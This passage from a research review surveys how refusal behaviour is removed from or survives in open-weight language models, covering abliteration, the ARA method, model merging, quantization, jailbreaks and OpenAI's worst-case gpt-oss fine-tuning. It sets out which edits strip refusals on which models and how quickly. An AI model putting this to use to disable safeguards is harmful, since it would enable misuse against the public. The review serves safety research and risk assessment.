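*Refusal Steering* (2025) examined a larger model, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen, and concluded that refusal is spread over many dimensions rather than lying in a single direction. It based this on the finding that the entries of the model's refusal vector shrink gradually, with no sharp drop after the first few. This is weak evidence, because a single direction can also have many sizeable entries. For example, the vector (0.6, 0.8) has two large entries but points in one direction.

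Safety training can apparently change where a model represents refusal, but more of it doesn't necessarily make that representation more complex. Young cites an experiment on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model in which training on more varied refusal openings spread refusal over more directions and made the single-direction edit less effective. Young also cites a study in which adversarial safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model left refusal just as low-dimensional and moved it to an earlier layer.

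### Recognising harm and refusing

The difference in average activations between harmful and harmless prompts combines two signals, the harmfulness of the prompt and the model's upcoming refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found a direction for each. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of whether the instruction was harmful. According to *Minionese* (2026), which summarises this work, the harmfulness signal comes from the instruction itself and the refusal signal from the tokens just after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal.

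Later studies found the same separation using other methods. In *HARC* (2026), the two directions are furthest apart in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers and represents it in nearly the same way across languages. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal grows from a size of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. It stays nearly perpendicular to the harm direction throughout, with a cosine similarity between -0.10 and 0.10.

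The most independent evidence that a model can lose refusal while still detecting harm comes from a method other than removing directions. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied experimental models that pass text through the same layers several times, and reduced the number of passes. After a single pass, one 1.4-billion-parameter model kept 96% of its ability to detect harm, as measured from its internal state, but only 16% of its refusal behaviour by the study's measure. Refusal fell much faster than harm detection in all three models. However, general ability also fell, and refusal fell faster than general ability in only one of the three.

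*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested four models and found that refusal depends specifically on harm in two of them and on broader moral content in a third. What it depends on in the fourth was unclear. Only one of the two harm results is supported by a causal test. An effect in Llama 3.1 8B also disappeared when the researchers compared it with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction.

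If these findings hold for abliterated models, the edit removes the model's response to harm but leaves its recognition of harm largely intact. That would agree with *Any-Depth Alignment*, where a simple classifier could still tell harmful answers from harmless ones partway through. The averages may not isolate refusal cleanly, however. Young cites an experiment in which the harmless prompts covered the same topics as the harmful ones, and the resulting direction did not work as a refusal direction at all.

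### Five older and newer releases

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024. The developer of Heretic, an open-source tool that automates abliteration, has said that removing a direction usually works easily on older models but is "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. Heretic therefore includes another method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), which adjusts each targeted matrix until outputs on harmful prompts resemble outputs on harmless ones, without looking for a direction. In principle, this can remove refusal even when it is spread across many parts of the model.

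Young tested the developer's claim in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. The direction-based edits were a plain single-direction edit, the refined version, the multi-direction version and, on the smallest pair only, one further method. Young made 100 attempts with each method on each model and kept the edit with the fewest refusals among those that barely changed how the model began its answers to harmless prompts. Young measured that change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and set the limit at 0.1.

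Each selected model then answered 972 held-out harmful prompts, and the judge model WildGuard labelled the refusals. The first three columns of figures show the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The last column shows the lowest refusal rate any of these methods reached on each model.

| Pair (older → newer) | Unedited | Direction-based edits (average) | ARA | Lowest rate reached |
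| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9% → 14.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7% → 18.0% |

After direction-based edits, the newer model in each pair refused between 1 point less and 37 points more than the older one. After ARA, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. Newer models were therefore not consistently harder to edit.

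Three of the newer models refused clearly more than their predecessors before editing, so the refusals left after editing could reflect a higher starting point. In the larger Qwen pair and the small pair, the gap between the newer and older models was about the same before and after direction-based editing. The newer Mistral model's refusal rate started 17.9 points above its predecessor's and ended level with it, which suggests that its additional refusals were no harder to remove.

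### OLMo and Gemma

OLMo fits the developer's claim best. The two unedited models refused at almost the same rate, 83.2% and 84.1%. The refined single-direction edit cut the older model's rate to 3.6% but the newer one's only to 65.0%. ARA cut them to 13.3% and 10.8%. The newer model's higher refusal rate after direction-based editing held up with a second judge model and across different sources of prompts. Something about Olmo 3.1 makes it resist the removal of a direction but gives it little protection against ARA.

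Gemma 4's refusal rate depended on the editing method. The unedited model refused 89.3% of the prompts. It refused 90.1% after the plain single-direction edit, but only 0.6% after ARA, the lowest rate in the table. A tester who tried only the single-direction edit would have concluded that the model was highly resistant.

The average increase of 4.7 points for Gemma also depends on the choice of prompts. Young compiled 200 of the 972 prompts from collections of requests for malicious code, and on those the newer Gemma kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one after direction-based edits. On the other 772, which came from four public test sets, it kept 6.8 points less.

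Both families rescale the output of each edited matrix before adding it to the residual stream. The scaling differs between coordinates, which can weaken a direction-based edit. In the two-dimensional example, the projection produced (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. If the model then halves the second coordinate, the result is (0.8, −0.3), whose component along r is 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24, so part of the removed direction returns.

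Young corrected the refined edit for this effect. The correction removed another 19.9 points of refusal on Gemma 4, compared with 4.2 on Gemma 2, but it also seriously damaged Gemma 4's capability. In the OLMo pair, the newer model still kept 57.0 points more refusal than the older one. The architecture therefore explains some of Gemma 4's apparent resistance but little of Olmo 3.1's.

Young warns against concluding from ARA's success on these two families that newer models spread refusal over many components. ARA makes a rank-50 change to each matrix, while the direction-based edits make changes of rank 1 to 6, and it also has a different objective. Its success could come from the size and flexibility of the edit rather than from the geometry of refusal.

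### How much the results vary between runs

Each search involves chance, because the first 30 of its 100 attempts are random. To measure this effect, Young repeated all ten searches on the small Qwen pair with a different random seed. The refusal rate changed significantly every time, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. After ARA, the newer model's refusal rate was 14.2 points higher than the older model's with the first seed, but the two rates were equal with the second.

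Young estimated from these repeats that a single run has a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. Comparing an older and a newer model involves two runs, so the standard deviation of the difference is 9.2 × √2, or roughly 13 points. Young treated a difference as larger than noise only if it exceeded twice that, 25.9 points. Five of the 16 comparisons in the four larger pairs exceeded this threshold: two of the three direction-based edits for OLMo, the plain edit and ARA for the larger Qwen pair, and, by a small margin, ARA for Gemma.

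Even that may overstate the results, because a refusal rate near 0% or 100% has less room to vary than one near 50%, and ten repeats were not enough to show whether the noise is constant or depends on the rate. When Young combined the direction-based methods within each pair, the OLMo increase was the only change from either kind of edit that was distinguishable from the noise under both assumptions. The noise estimate comes from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, because Young ran each search on larger models only once.

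Across the four larger pairs, direction-based edits left an average of 12.8 points more refusal in the newer model than in the older one, with a 95% interval from −13.9 to +39.5. The data are therefore consistent with a general trend towards resistance but don't establish one. None of the four pairs matched Young's original prediction that the newer model would keep more refusal under every method. Young concludes that removal has not become uniformly harder, and that apparent resistance is specific to the pair of models, the method, the search budget and the way of measuring.

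That conclusion is well supported, partly because it is modest. The newer models also differ from the older ones in size, architecture and training data, so even the OLMo result can't be attributed to better safety training. Young did not register the study plan in advance and added several of the analyses after seeing the results. The refusal labels come from automatic judges, and no human checked them.

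The last column of the table may matter most for the security of open weights, because someone who wants refusals gone can try every method and keep whichever works. On that basis, the five newer models went from refusing between 73.6% and 89.9% of the prompts to refusing between 0.6% and 18.0%. Four of them kept slightly more refusal than their predecessors, but the largest gap is 13.3 points, well within the noise. In the four larger pairs, a second judge classed about three-quarters of the non-refusals as harmful.

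For the larger models, a direction-based search took a median of 18 minutes on one high-end GPU, and an ARA search took 81 minutes. Young describes the refusal that remains after such a search as an upper bound, because some edited versions uploaded by others refused less.

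## Experiments on merged and quantized models

Experiments show that merging and quantization can each make a model refuse less. They can also leave refusals alone or even increase them.

### How merging works

Task arithmetic is a more general way to merge models than averaging their weights. It takes a model θ0 from which all the parents descend and computes each parent's change from it, τi = θi − θ0. The merged model is

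θ = θ0 + Σ λi τi

where λi sets how much of parent i's change to include.

Suppose one weight is 0.40 in the pretrained-only version of the invented model Larkspur-8B, 0.46 in the safety-trained version and 0.42 in an uncensored one. The changes from the pretrained weight are +0.06 and +0.02. With both λs at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.40 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.44, the average of the two parents. With both at 1, it is 0.48, which is higher than either parent.

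Averaging the weights of a safety-trained model with those of its abliterated version halves the edit. In the earlier two-dimensional example, abliteration turned (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6). Averaging the original and edited matrices gives (1.4, 0.2), whose component along the refusal direction is 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1, half of the original 2. Halving this component does not necessarily halve the number of refusals. The merged model might refuse nearly everything or nearly nothing, and its refusal rate can only be found by testing.

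Several merging methods try to stop the parent models' changes from interfering with each other. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. TIES discards the smallest changes, works out for each weight whether the increases or the decreases are larger in total, and combines only the changes in that direction. DARE sets randomly chosen changes to zero and scales up the rest. Hobbyists also use DARE-TIES, which combines the two, and SLERP, which interpolates between two models' weights along an arc instead of a straight line.

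He et al. merged models specialised in five areas, including safety. The merged models kept an average of 83% to 90% of the specialists' performance, depending on the merging method. Those averages cover all five areas, so they don't show how much of the safety training survived.

### Merging with an unsafe parent

A 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch", showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can produce an unsafe model, according to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026). Two experiments from 2026 suggest that this depends on which model the misaligned one is merged with and on how strongly each model's training changed its weights.

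In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged LoRA add-ons trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, either with each other or with a harmless add-on scaled to the same size. Before merging, models with the bad-advice add-ons also give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The table shows how much of this broad misalignment remained after merging. When both add-ons are misaligned, 100% means the weighted average of their separate misalignment rates.

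| Weight given to the second add-on | Qwen2.5-14B, second also misaligned | Qwen2.5-14B, second harmless | Llama 3.1 8B, second also misaligned | Llama 3.1 8B, second harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

In these experiments, one misaligned parent did not make an equal-weight merge broadly misaligned, but two did. Merging reduced broad misalignment more than it reduced the harmful behavior the add-ons had been trained on directly. When the harmless add-on was weighted at 40%, the medical version of Qwen kept only 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its bad medical advice. Someone who tested that merge only with general questions might therefore approve a model that still gives dangerous medical answers.

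This result may not apply to refusals, because these models give bad answers to innocent questions, whereas an uncensored model answers harmful requests. Choudhary and colleagues tested refusals using two fine-tuned versions of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. One had learned to refuse jailbreak prompts and refused 88.0% of them. The other had learned to grade how harmful medical prompts are and refused only 0.8% of the jailbreak prompts. Merging the two in equal proportions, using four different methods, gave refusal rates between 81.1% and 85.3%, close to that of the first model.

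The likely reason is that refusal training used about 29 times as many examples and changed each layer four to five times as much. An equal merge halves both parents' changes, so the change from refusal training remains larger. When the researchers cut the refusal training to the same number of examples, that parent refused 77.0% of the jailbreaks. The merges then refused 58.8% with plain averaging or SLERP, 69.2% with TIES and 29.2% with DARE-TIES, a gap of 40 percentage points between the best and worst recipes. However, the shorter training also made the parent itself refuse less often, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the size of the change.

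The grading model is an imperfect stand-in for an uncensored parent, because a model that responds to a jailbreak with a grade has neither refused nor helped. Abliteration's low-rank changes may be small compared with those from a long fine-tuning run, so they might also be outweighed in a merge. This is a guess, since neither experiment used an abliterated parent.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merging could in principle also create problems that neither parent model had. Zhou and Rodolà tested one unusual ability, reading another model's internal activations to extract a secret word it has learned to hide, and found that merging did not produce it. A model trained on two tasks together succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with at most 9.5% for models trained on either task alone and between 6.2% and 12.6% for merges of those models. This result is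 mildly reassuring, but it covers only one ability.

### Blending in the pretrained-only model

Merging can weaken a model's safety even when none of the parent models has been uncensored. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended instruction-tuned models with their own pretrained-only versions, mainly to make them less overconfident. It also measured safety on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text where higher scores are safer. Blending in only 10% of the pretrained-only model lowered Gemma 3 12B's score from 86.4 to 58.2 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 82.8 to 58.1. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge rose by only 2 to 4 points.

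The paper argues that these blends add no new risk, since the pretrained-only model is already public and any blend is at least as safe as that model. Its Qwen results contradict the second claim, because all nine blends scored lower on ToxiGen than the pretrained-only Qwen, which scored 60.3.

The first claim is also doubtful, because a blend can be much more useful than the pretrained-only model. On a test of following instructions, the pretrained-only Gemma scored 19.4%, a SLERP blend with 10% of its weights scored 76.2%, and the instruction-tuned model scored 77.1%. Someone who makes such a blend may get a capable assistant with weaker safety behaviour. But ToxiGen doesn't measure refusals, so its results don't show how often the blends would decline a harmful request.

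### Merges that restore safety

Merging can also repair the damage that ordinary fine-tuning accidentally does to safety training. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) introduced a method called RESTA. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples and subtracted the resulting weights from the original weights to get a "safety vector". They added half of this vector to versions of Llama 2 that had become less safe after fine-tuning on everyday instructions, code or mathematics. On three existing safety tests, the average share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with LoRA, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned ones. Task scores fell by an average of 2.4% and 0.5%, respectively.

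The arithmetic also works in reverse. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that subtracting the change safety training made to a model's weights can recover an unaligned version. In RESTA, subtracting the full safety vector from the original Llama 2 exactly recovers the model that Bhardwaj and colleagues had trained on harmful examples.

Unlike RESTA, which changes the whole model, *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) merges only the layers that seem to have become less safe. For each layer, it subtracts the pretrained-only weights from the safety-trained weights to estimate which changes are associated with safety. It then measures how closely the fine-tuning update lines up with those changes. If the match falls below a threshold, it blends that layer's update with one from a model given extra safety training.

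The experiment compared the methods on models fine-tuned for school mathematics. Each cell below gives the share of harmful answers on the DirectHarm test, followed by the mathematics score.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeMERGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% / 22.7% | 27.8% / 27.4% | 7.5% / 24.9% | 7.5% / 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% / 73.8% | 28.3% / 78.2% | 11.9% / 74.2% | 8.8% / 78.5% |
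| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% / 58.4% | 25.3% / 70.1% | 18.8% / 60.7% | 8.2% / 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% / 54.6% | 22.1% / 77.0% | 18.3% / 56.3% | 10.1% / 78.4% |

RESTA removed much of the added harm but also erased most of the mathematics gains in three of the four models. SafeMERGE kept nearly all of those gains, and three of its models gave fewer harmful answers than the originals. Some of that improvement probably comes from the extra safety training rather than the merging. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on medical questions, RESTA reduced harmful answers to 5.8%, compared with 8.1% for SafeMERGE, but RESTA's medical score was 15 points lower.

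Simpler merging methods may also help. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports that merging in the weight changes from safety training made medical and financial Llama 3 models safer, with little loss of expertise. All these methods are useful only when the person modifying the model wants it to be safe.

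### Merges on Hugging Face

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs identified 547 uncensored merges on Hugging Face, most often built from Llama and Mistral models. The company used a language model to sort the model pages into categories and did not test how the merges behave. Published safety tests of merges from public hubs are hard to find.

A merge of two uncensored parents will probably stay uncensored, since merges of two misaligned add-ons stayed misaligned in laboratory tests. A merge of an uncensored parent with a safety-trained one could be censored or uncensored, depending on the recipe, the proportions and how much each parent was changed. There seem to be no published refusal rates for merges of an abliterated model with a safety-trained one by any of the common recipes, including plain averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES.

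### Rounding a weight

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value from a short list. Two bits can represent 4 values, 4 bits 16 values and 8 bits 256 values. A common scheme divides the weights into small groups, often of 64, and spaces the available values evenly across each group's range.

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, and one of them is 0.137. At 4 bits, the 16 available values are 0.05 apart and the nearest is 0.150, so the rounding error is +0.013. At 8 bits, the values are about 0.003 apart and the error is +0.001. At 2 bits, the only values are −0.30, −0.05, 0.20 and 0.45, so the weight becomes 0.20. The error is +0.063, almost half the original weight.

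The quantization methods AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to reduce the damage from rounding a model's weights. Q4_K_M is a popular 4-bit scheme in GGUF, the file format of the llama.cpp runtime. MXFP4 is a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values.

### Refusals at 8, 4 and fewer bits

Refusal rates generally change little at 8 bits, but results at 4 bits are mixed. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared quantized copies of three small models with the originals. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued with harmful content. In another, the model answered 400 jailbreak prompts without any supplied opening.

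The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of harmful or compliant answers for the test in which each model changed most clearly. A positive number means the quantized copy was less safe.

| Format | Qwen2.5-3B, answer started for it | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Standard 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | conversion failed | −5.2 |
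| MXFP4 (4-bit) | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The standard 4-bit version of Qwen complied with more harmful requests, while that of Llama complied with fewer. The Llama version also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test. The changes in the 8-bit and Q4_K_M versions were small enough to be due to chance.

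Other audits also disagree with each other. Kaya cites one by Kadadekar (2026), in which AWQ, GPTQ and 2- to 3-bit GGUF quantization changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, but Q4_K_M never changed them by more than 3. In another, by Prasad and Pal (2026), some models refused more often after quantization. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) audited 66 quantized models and found that no method was consistently the safest. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse.

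There is more evidence of serious loss below 4 bits. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals on 320 harmful prompts at several levels of precision. It compressed the KV cache, which stores a running model's results for text it has already processed, but not the model's weights. Gemma 2 9B refused 72.8% of the prompts without compression, 73.1% at 4 bits, 71.6% at 3 bits and 13.4% at 2 bits. DeepSeek 7B's refusal rate fell from 51.9% to 32.8% at 3 bits, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 65.3% to 76.6% at 3 bits and then fell to 34.7% at 2 bits.

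These figures show what happens when rounding disturbs a model's computation, but they don't directly predict the effect of rounding its weights. A fall in refusals at 2 bits may also overstate the danger, since a badly damaged model may produce only nonsense.

### Why the results conflict

Kaya tested whether any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would have the same effect. Some of the models Kaya built had mirror-image errors, which are the same size as the rounding errors but in the opposite direction. In the worked example, rounding moves the weight from 0.137 to 0.150, and a mirror-image error would move it to 0.124. Other models had the real errors shuffled within each group, or random errors of the same overall size.

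The shuffled and random errors had little effect on average, at +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. The mirror-image errors reversed both shifts, to −3.0 and +3.7, though neither figure is statistically significant by itself. Doubling or halving the real errors scaled the effects roughly in proportion. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the exact pattern of rounding. Two tools can round the same model differently, so two accurate audits of it can reach opposite conclusions.

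The evidence is less clear for Llama, where the shuffled errors alone produced about half the real shift. Some of its change may therefore be a more general response to disturbance. The experiment also covers only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

Differences in measurement add to the disagreement. Even for 8-bit copies, the judge model's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. An audit would therefore find an effect if it counted changed answers, but not if it compared overall rates. The results also depend on who judges the answers. For the standard 4-bit Qwen, the increase in harmful answers was 6.2 points by the judge model's verdicts and 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4 for the latter. Much of the gap came from answers that hit the length limit just as they began to comply.

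Ordinary quality checks may miss these changes. With half the real rounding error, Llama assigned almost the same probabilities to harmless text as the original model did, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was already 5.8 percentage points lower.

### Accidental losses and copied ones

A 4-bit model that never refuses may have lost its refusals before it was quantized. Suppose Larkspur-8B complies with 4% of harmful requests and its 4-bit copy with 7%. Quantization accounts for the 3-point increase. If Larkspur-8B-uncensored complies with 90% and its 4-bit copy with 89%, the refusals were lost before quantization. The repackaged uncensored models that 10a Labs counts are like the second case, because the people who convert them start from models that others have already uncensored.

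Quantizing a model is unlikely to undo the deliberate removal of its safety training. The largest shift in Kaya's table is 16 points, while abliteration raised Qwen 7B's compliance by 72 points in an experiment by Arditi and colleagues. Someone can also build a model that behaves safely at full precision and unsafely once quantized.

Several widely used formats still lack good safety evidence. EXL2, which 10a Labs lists among the common formats for repackaged uncensored models, appears to have no published refusal tests. Kaya did not cover three other common options: GGUF files that use sample text to decide which weights need the most precision, the bitsandbytes library, and models that developers train to tolerate quantization. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and otherwise testing each quantized copy against its original, since neither bits per weight nor general quality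 predicted whether a copy's refusals would change.

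## Measurements of capability before and after refusals are removed

The quality of a model's answers limits how much harm it can do once its refusals are removed. Researchers have therefore tested models before and after removal on mathematics, science, biology and hacking, where they can check whether an answer is right. In most of these tests, careful removal reduces the model's ability only slightly and adds no new ability.

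### Willingness and ability

Suppose a model attempts a share C of harmful requests and succeeds at a share Q of those it attempts. The share of all requests on which it gives useful help is

S = C × Q

A hypothetical model, Larkspur-8B, complies with 4% of requests, and 30% of its compliant answers are useful (Q). S, the share of all requests that get a useful answer, is therefore 1.2%. If an uncensored version complies with 90% of requests but the edit lowers Q slightly, to 28%, S is 25.2%, or 21 times as high. If Q is zero, S is zero however often the model complies.

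A model can refuse one task that it is able to do and attempt another that it is not, as OpenAI's gpt-oss did. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused, while a version that OpenAI trained further scored above the human expert baseline. In simulated computer networks, gpt-oss never refused, but it completed none of the attacks without hints.

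Z.ai's GLM-5.2 can do some hacking tasks and doesn't refuse them, even without modification. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that its cyber capabilities are similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and that its safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. By contrast, Larkspur-8B might refuse a request for a browser exploit and also be unable to write one.

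Removing Larkspur's refusals would therefore not help an attacker with that task. Young cites a study that found a similar limit in real models. Abliterated code models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded. In the security experiment Young also cites, where compliance rose far more than the task score, the model already scored 0.46 when it complied with only a tenth of unsafe requests, so most of its failures on the task probably had some cause other than refusal.

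### How much ability the edit costs

Abliteration can damage a model's capabilities because it changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) tested four tools on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The capability tests covered academic knowledge, common sense and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mathematics was the most sensitive, with GSM8K scores changing by between +1.51 and −18.81 percentage points depending on the tool and the model. In the worst case, a model's score fell from about 71% to about 52%, a relative loss of 26.5%.

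Two tools that make a single pass over the model, DECCP and ErisForge, did far better, with average GSM8K changes of −0.13 and −0.28 points across three models. The standard error of a single score was 1.23 to 1.38 points, so neither these averages nor the best result, +1.51, can be distinguished from no change. The effects of Heretic's automated search depended heavily on the model. Three models are a small sample, but enough to show that abliteration doesn't have to make a model noticeably worse.

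Young suggests that mathematics suffers most because a small disturbance early in a solution can spoil everything after it. On a ten-step problem, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves the problem about 90% of the time. At 97% per step, it solves the problem about 74% of the time. Errors have much less opportunity to build up in a multiple-choice question about history.

The same reasoning may explain why a common quality check is unreliable. In the November 2026 study of older and newer releases, Young found that keeping an edit's effect on the first token of harmless answers small did not limit capability loss. A check on the first token can't detect a model that starts its answers normally but goes wrong later.

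Standard benchmarks can miss other side effects. Young cites a study in which abliteration made a model's decisions more optimistic on a task the model had never refused. Such a model might give users worse advice even if its mathematics score hadn't changed.

The large losses show what a careless edit can do, not what an attacker who tries several edits has to accept.

### Jailbreaks that spoil the answer

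It is hard to tell how good a harmful answer is without an expert, and a model that refuses gives no answer to compare it with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to decline mathematics or biology, broke the refusals with eight different methods, and marked the answers. They define the "jailbreak tax" as

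tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The second accuracy counts only the questions that the model actually answered, so a weak jailbreak isn't penalised for leaving some refusals in place.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. PAIR, a jailbreak that uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the target answers, reduced accuracy by up to 91% in relative terms, to about 8%. Filling the prompt with many examples of compliant answers largely preserved accuracy, as did fine-tuning the refusals away.

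Nikolić and colleagues also tested refusals that a developer had trained into a model itself. They reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. They measured the model's baseline accuracy on versions about unicorns and magic potions, in case odd wording alone made the problems harder. Several jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. In one example, a jailbroken model worked confidently through a problem about smugglers' pay and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

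For open-weight models, the fine-tuning result matters most, but it may slightly overstate how much capability the models keep. The researchers fine-tuned them on legitimate questions and answers, which could have refreshed the skill being tested. They were also removing a refusal they had only just added. However, OpenAI's work on gpt-oss supports the result. Its researchers removed refusals that came from the company's full safety training, and the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

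Studies disagree about whether more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that, for most jailbreaks, the loss was about as large in the bigger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) extended the tests to frontier models and found that the loss shrinks substantially as models become more capable, with one attack causing a negligible loss. The newer result is the better guide to current models. The two findings may be compatible, since making a Llama model larger may not have the same effect as training a new model a year or more later. The question matters less to an attacker who can edit the weights, because fine-tuning already caused little loss of accuracy in the older models.

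### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the hypothetical attacker as a skilled team with good data, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such a team couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but it could train an existing one much further. OpenAI's researchers took the attacker's role, using the company's own reinforcement learning system, and did not release the resulting weights.

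First they rewarded the 120-billion-parameter model for complying with unsafe prompts until its refusal rate was near zero. Then they tried to make it more capable. For biology, they trained the model to search the web while answering and gave it a mixture of public and internal biology data, including laboratory protocols with errors deliberately inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

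The comparison models were three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's hosted o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, while the cybersecurity tests used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

Biology scores rose substantially. On the questions about creating biological threats, the model went from zero to above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of the experts' 54% on finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had built training data to address that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access.

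The researchers attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. Removing refusals exposed knowledge the model already had. Browsing added information from the internet, most of which would presumably be available to any other model that could search.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. There were no refusals to remove, and the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Several other approaches, such as training on successful solutions from a stronger model, added no more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up on a promising approach too early or wasting time on slow commands. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on these general skills, so there was little left to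 gain from training on a few hundred hacking puzzles.

The researchers estimated that the model could also solve 75% of the professional challenges by retrying, with 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI was judging its own product, but some of its choices made gpt-oss look more dangerous than its rivals. For instance, it gave the other open-weight models no equivalent training, which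 understates what an attacker could do with them. Other choices made gpt-oss look less dangerous. The training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

### GLM-5.3 and browser exploits

In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published Anthropic's tests of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview can. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of this ability.

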